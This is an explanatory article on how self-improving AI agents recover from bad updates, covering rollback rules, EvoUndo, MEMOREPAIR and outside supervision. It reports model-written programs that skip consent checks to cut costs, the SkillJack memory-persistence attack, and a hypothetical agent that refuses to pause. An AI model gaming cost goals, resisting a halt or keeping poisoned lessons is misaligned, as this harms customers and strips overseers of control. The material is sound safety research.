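Those results come from the original tests. On separate tests that the researchers kept out of the whole process, 25 programs were unsafe with old scores and three with updated scores. One of those three programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking one request updated the shared number, which made an outdated answer to another request look current. The original tests did not cover that sequence.

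All 22 unsafe programs in the archive study came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but a stronger model isn't always at fault. In another study using Casbin, an existing program for managing permissions, old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe with Sonnet as the editor. Rechecking the archived programs fixed all 12.

### When every candidate fails

Many systems keep the current version if they reject every proposed replacement. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, $w_{g-1}$ is the version that is running, and $A_g$ is the set of versions that pass the current tests, chosen from the running version and two proposals. The next version to run is

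$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best version in } A_g, & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty,} \\ w_{g-1}, & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty.} \end{cases}$$

The second line keeps the current version running when $A_g$ is empty. This is a sensible precaution when the current version works, and Exo does something similar when its guardian rejects a new version. But here the current version is tested too, so an empty $A_g$ means that it has also failed.

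In one history, Devstral 2 wrote a program that reused a user's consent without checking whether it was still valid. The program cut the routine cost from 1,584 units to 396, but committed 15 unauthorised acts in the 24 test sequences that Zhang and colleagues used to measure safety. The system adopted the program in generation 3, when it was using only half of its tests. From generation 4 it used all of them and rejected both the program and every replacement in each generation, but the program was still running when the experiment ended in generation 12.

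To isolate the effect of the rule, Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and asked both GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 for two repairs to each program. Both of GPT's repairs failed for six programs, and both of Sonnet's failed for eight. In all 14 cases, the rule left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original program was safe. The tests and proposed repairs were identical, so the difference came entirely from the choice of which program to run.

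In a longer study of 198 histories, 346 generations ran an unsafe program after full testing began. Each time, the system had just rejected the program but kept it because both replacements had failed. All but one of these generations involved Qwen3 Coder, and they came from only nine starting programs, so the count is weak evidence of how often other agents would get stuck.

The safer rule is to go back to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or to pause if none does. A version that passed the old tests may fail the current ones. The researchers checked the most recent version that had passed all the old tests in each of the 72 histories with new permission rules. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 had other faults.

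Sometimes no earlier version works. In 24 further histories, the researchers added a requirement that every existing program failed, including the original. The models wrote a working repair in the first generation in 23 of these histories and in the second generation in the remaining one. Pausing avoided one generation of unsafe operation. A pause also stops useful work, so the shop would need staff to handle complaints until the agent was back.

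### Which version to repair

A system can run one version while a model edits another. Zhang and colleagues used 42 failed programs to compare editing the failed program with editing the original. Both groups of models received the same test failures and had six generations to find a repair. The "original editors" in the table are Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, which had produced the failed programs.

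| Editor | Still unsafe after editing the failed program (of 42) | Still unsafe after editing the original (of 42) | Still unsafe after editing the failed program but running the original when all candidates failed (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original editors | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the original helped the weaker models most, and Qwen accounted for most of the difference. The experiment doesn't show why, but a model that edits failed code may keep the shortcut and try to patch it, whereas the original code has no shortcut. The stronger models needed less help, but even GPT left an incorrect program running in 7 of 252 generations while it worked on repairs. Running the original during repairs prevented this in all seven cases.

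Telling the original editing models more about the failures may have helped. When they saw only half of the test results, 20 of the 42 programs were still unsafe after they edited the failed code, compared with 14 when they saw all the results and examples of the failures. That difference could be due to chance.

The shop could apply this by having a model write new refund lessons from last month's memory instead of the memory that contains the bad rule. The shop would lose any good lessons from the past month unless somebody tested them and added them back.

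### How much of the improvement survives

Recovery rules are useful only if they leave some benefit from self-improvement, since a shop could avoid bad updates by never updating its agent. Zhang and colleagues measured that benefit over 12 generations with 288 sets of matched histories. The table gives the results when the models' goal was to cut costs.

| Rule | Unsafe at the end (of 288) | Fully correct at the end (of 288) | Running cost saved |
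|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version and keep it if all candidates fail | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original version | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised acts as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Restore an earlier version that passes current checks | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Run all tests from the first generation | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The first rule reduced cost the most, but partly because programs skipped necessary checks. In the consent tasks, updates under this rule made safe programs unsafe 61 times, and 60 of those new versions also cost less. Safe programs sometimes have to cost more. In one four-request test, a repaired program asked for consent four times instead of once, which raised the cost from 16 units to 50, and it refused the two requests made after the user had withdrawn consent.

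Blocking unauthorised acts prevented harm but didn't repair the programs, so 35 of them still failed to do their work properly.

The savings leave out the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before the next update, testing would cost more than the updates saved. With 100 batches per version, the rule that restores earlier versions cut the total cost, including testing, by about 35% compared with running the original program throughout. An agent that rewrites itself after every conversation would therefore gain much less than one that updates once a month.

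These are small, artificial tasks, and the researchers supplied a correct original program, the rules and accurate tests. They also had models revise the workflow of agents in simulated airline and retail conversations, but could not establish whether unauthorised actions became more or less common as the workflow changed. In the main experiments, a separate, unchanging model wrote every update, so the results don't show whether a failed agent can write its own repair.

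### Undoing one update and keeping the rest

Restoring an old version also removes every good update made since. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder task of undoing a single change to an agent's harness.

Suppose an agent raises the time it waits for a reply from 30 seconds to 60. The settings then contain only the number 60, so the agent cannot undo the change unless it saved the old value first. An instruction to set the value back to 30 would be wrong on a machine where it used to be 45. If the setting didn't exist before, the agent has to delete it to undo the change.

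Sah and colleagues therefore require an update to be reversible from many different starting points. Let $s$ be the state of the harness before the update and $m(s)$ its state afterwards. Before the update, a small program saves whatever information it will need to undo the change, written $w(s)$. A recovery program $u$ later uses this information to restore the old state. Slightly simplified, an update is recoverable if some pair of programs $w$ and $u$ satisfies

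$$\Pr_{s \sim Q}\bigl[\,u(m(s), w(s)) \simeq s\,\bigr] \ge \tau,$$

where $Q$ is a range of possible starting states and $\tau$ is the required success rate, set at 85%. The sign $\simeq$ means that the restored state matches the old one in every respect that matters, though details such as a file's timestamp may differ. The agent must also declare which parts of the harness the update changes. A separate program compares the harness before and after, and rejects the update if it had any undeclared effects.

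To allow for luck, the main experiment set its passing marks above 85%. A recovery program had to work in all ten practice states and in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets. One hidden set contained unfamiliar conditions, such as new settings or a network connection already in use.

Sah and colleagues gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 600 tasks that required a change to a harness. The model made a useful change in 478 of them, but in 197 of those (41%) its recovery program failed the test. Recovery never failed for changes to simple settings. The worst results were for middleware, the chain of steps that processes each message, where in 75 of 100 tasks the model made a useful change that it could not undo.

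### Why better prompts did not produce better repairs

The researchers then told the model that its recovery programs had failed and gave it up to four attempts to fix them. They tried four kinds of feedback, from a general error message to specific advice, but none fixed any of the 197 failures. Starting again without feedback fixed six.

The main obstacle was the set of commands the model could use. The basic recovery language could save and restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules for routing work, but it had no command for restoring the order of a chain of steps. Suppose the shop's harness masks bank details, then translates the message, then stores it. If an update puts a new step at the front, the recovery program has to restore the old sequence, and better feedback can't help if no command does this.

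With the basic language, an automatic procedure with full information could undo only 48 of the 197 changes. The same procedure undid 191 with a richer language, which added commands for ordered steps, files, network connections and event listeners (code that runs when something happens), and for undoing several changes in the right order. Faults in the procedure caused the other six failures, so those changes may be recoverable too.

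The table shows how many failures the model itself fixed with each language. The detailed feedback listed the parts of the harness that the recovery program had failed to restore.

| Feedback | Basic language (of 197) | Richer language (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 180 |
| Detailed | 38 | 167 |

In 290 of its 691 responses with the basic language and detailed feedback, the model tried to use unavailable commands, so its output often reflected some of what the repair needed.

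In the richer language, gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse with detailed feedback than with general feedback, but Qwen3.8-27B did not. The richer language also helped Qwen3.8-27B less. Of 48 failures that could not be fixed in the basic language, Qwen3.8-27B fixed 18 and gpt-oss-120b fixed 47.

The 180 repairs probably overstate how well the method would work on new tasks, because the model saw summaries of its results on the hidden states while making them. Counting the updates that were already reversible, 461 of the 600 tasks (77%) ended with a useful change that the model could undo. Sah and colleagues later used 300 new tasks, withheld all information about the hidden states and tested each recovery program in 100 hidden states. With ten practice states, as before, 126 tasks (42%) succeeded. The drop is large, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

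Using more practice states made approvals of recovery programs more reliable but less common. With two practice states, 30 of the 179 programs that passed on them failed the hidden test. With 20, all 105 programs that passed on them also passed the hidden test, but the system rejected 47 others that would have passed it.

### A simple copy often works better

The agent may not need to write a recovery program. Sah and colleagues compared EvoUndo with snapshots, which are copies of the old state. In this test, one update changed the harness, a useful second update followed, and the system had to undo the first without losing the second.

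| Method | Second update changed a different part (of 300) | Second update changed the same part (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole harness | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of only what the first update changed | 300 | 159 |
| EvoUndo | 243 | 131 |

Restoring the whole harness always erased the second update. Copying only what the first update changed did better than EvoUndo in both cases, and EvoUndo never succeeded where this simpler method failed. EvoUndo may still be useful for things that software can't copy directly, such as a live network connection, but Sah and colleagues haven't shown that it does better there.

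The right-hand column is probably closer to the problem in self-evolving agents, because they often save many lessons in one place. If the refund rule and 50 later lessons are in the same file, restoring the old file deletes all 51. Saving each lesson as a separate record makes it easy to delete one, but doesn't show which others depend on it.

### Finding what a bad update left behind

Deleting a bad memory doesn't remove any summaries, skills or tools that the agent made using it. Chen and colleagues cite SkillJack, an attack in which a saved skill remains after the record it came from is deleted.

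Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a way to clean up descendants.

1. The system withdraws everything derived from the bad memory, so that the agent can't use it during the repair.
2. It rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid.
3. It makes a rebuilt item available only if the item passes a check and everything it depends on is valid too.

In tests on two benchmarks, systems without this kind of repair exposed agents to invalid memories at rates of 69.8% to 94.3%. *MEMOREPAIR* reduced the rate to zero. It also recovered 91% to 94% as many valid items as a system that tried to repair everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

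The zero depends on a complete record of which memories influenced which others. Such a record is almost useless when an agent loads all its lessons into every prompt, as the shop's harness does. The refund rule was in the prompt each time the model wrote a later lesson, and the record can't show whether the rule affected, for example, a lesson about greeting customers. To be safe, the shop would have to withdraw every lesson written since the rule, which is nearly the same as restoring an old copy. If the harness loaded only the lessons relevant to each conversation, far fewer lessons would be possible descendants of the rule.

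In their October 2026 survey, which drew on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on repairing the descendants of a failed update, and on what happens when the agent starts learning again, as "sparse". They found much more work on which updates to save, which memories to retrieve and how to contain a failure.

They also distinguish between blocking a harmful act, repairing the memory that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that memory. A payment service that refuses a bad refund has only blocked the act. The rule behind the refund is still in memory and may affect a decision that the payment service doesn't check, such as whether to send a free replacement. Researchers can demonstrate an attack with one success, but to show that a repair is complete, they have to check everywhere the bad lesson might still have an effect. A week without incidents is weak evidence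 of a complete repair, because a bad lesson can stay unused until a relevant complaint arrives.

An agent can also fail again for new reasons. In one of Zhang and colleagues' histories, the chosen program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93. All four programs were different, so the second failure came from new edits and not from a return to the old faulty program. A test run immediately after the repair would have missed it.

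### Acts and weights that files cannot restore

Restoring an agent's files changes what it will do next but not what it has already done. A customer keeps the refund, and anybody who received a private email has read it. Sah and colleagues leave outside services out of their model and say that irreversible effects need compensation, a further action that makes up for the harm. Compensation can fail, because some customers would refuse to return their refunds if the shop asked.

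For such acts, fast detection matters more than fast rollback. Suppose a bad rule costs the shop £1,000 a week and could appear at any time. If the shop tests its agent every four weeks, the rule will run for two weeks on average and cost £2,000 before anyone finds it. Weekly tests would reduce this to £500. Restoring the old memory in one second rather than one hour would save almost nothing. The shop could also hold large refunds for two days before paying them, to give itself time to cancel some of the bad ones.

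If the shop retrains its model on records of generous refunds, deleting those records later does not undo the change to the model's weights. A system such as ENGRAM moves experience from memory into the weights and then deletes the memory, which is the easiest thing to inspect. The shop can load an older copy of the weights if it kept one, but it then loses everything the model has learned since.

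Removing one lesson from the weights is harder than deleting a sentence from a file, because no particular number in the model contains the lesson. Chen and colleagues warn that trying to make a model unlearn a lesson may remove the visible behaviour but leave some of the lesson's influence. The behaviour can then return when somebody rewords a request or trains the model further. A change to the weights can also affect every task the model does, whereas a saved memory has an effect only when the harness loads it.

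### Which parts of recovery need an outsider

A monolithic agent could adopt many of these measures without a second agent. Its harness could copy whatever an update is about to change, record where each lesson came from, and revise old test scores when the rules change. The agent could repair an earlier version instead of the failed one, and pause when no version passes. But these measures are dependable only in a fixed core, where a bad update can't switch them off or delete the copies.

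Detecting a failure usually requires information from outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues supplied the new permission rules and the tests for them in their experiments, so the systems never had to discover that anything had changed. The shop's agent would have to learn from the shop that the refund policy was different, or from the accounts that losses were rising. Thinking harder about its own records is unlikely to be enough. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they try to correct it without outside information.

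An outside investigator also needs to see which memories the agent used. Chen and colleagues' safety survey describes a study in which a fault in an agent's shared memory looked like a fault in the model's alignment. A company that made this mistake might retrain its model and leave the bad memory in place.

The case for outside control is strongest when a failed version has to be stopped, because an agent that has learned to value star ratings above everything else could decide that it is working well and refuse to pause. Ouroboros lets an agent change the mechanism that rescues its work, but a separate supervisor keeps the power to halt and restore the agent.

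Writing the repair is the easiest task to leave to the agent, as long as something outside the agent tests the result and runs a safe version in the meantime. A poor repair then wastes time but does no further harm. The agent can also help search for descendants, because it can read thousands of memories faster than a person can. But it shouldn't decide alone that the search is finished, because a bad lesson that still affects its judgment could make other bad lessons look reasonable.

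Actions that nobody can undo need a check before they happen. The shop's payment service can enforce a refund limit or a two-day wait, and the agent doesn't need to be given permission to change either rule.
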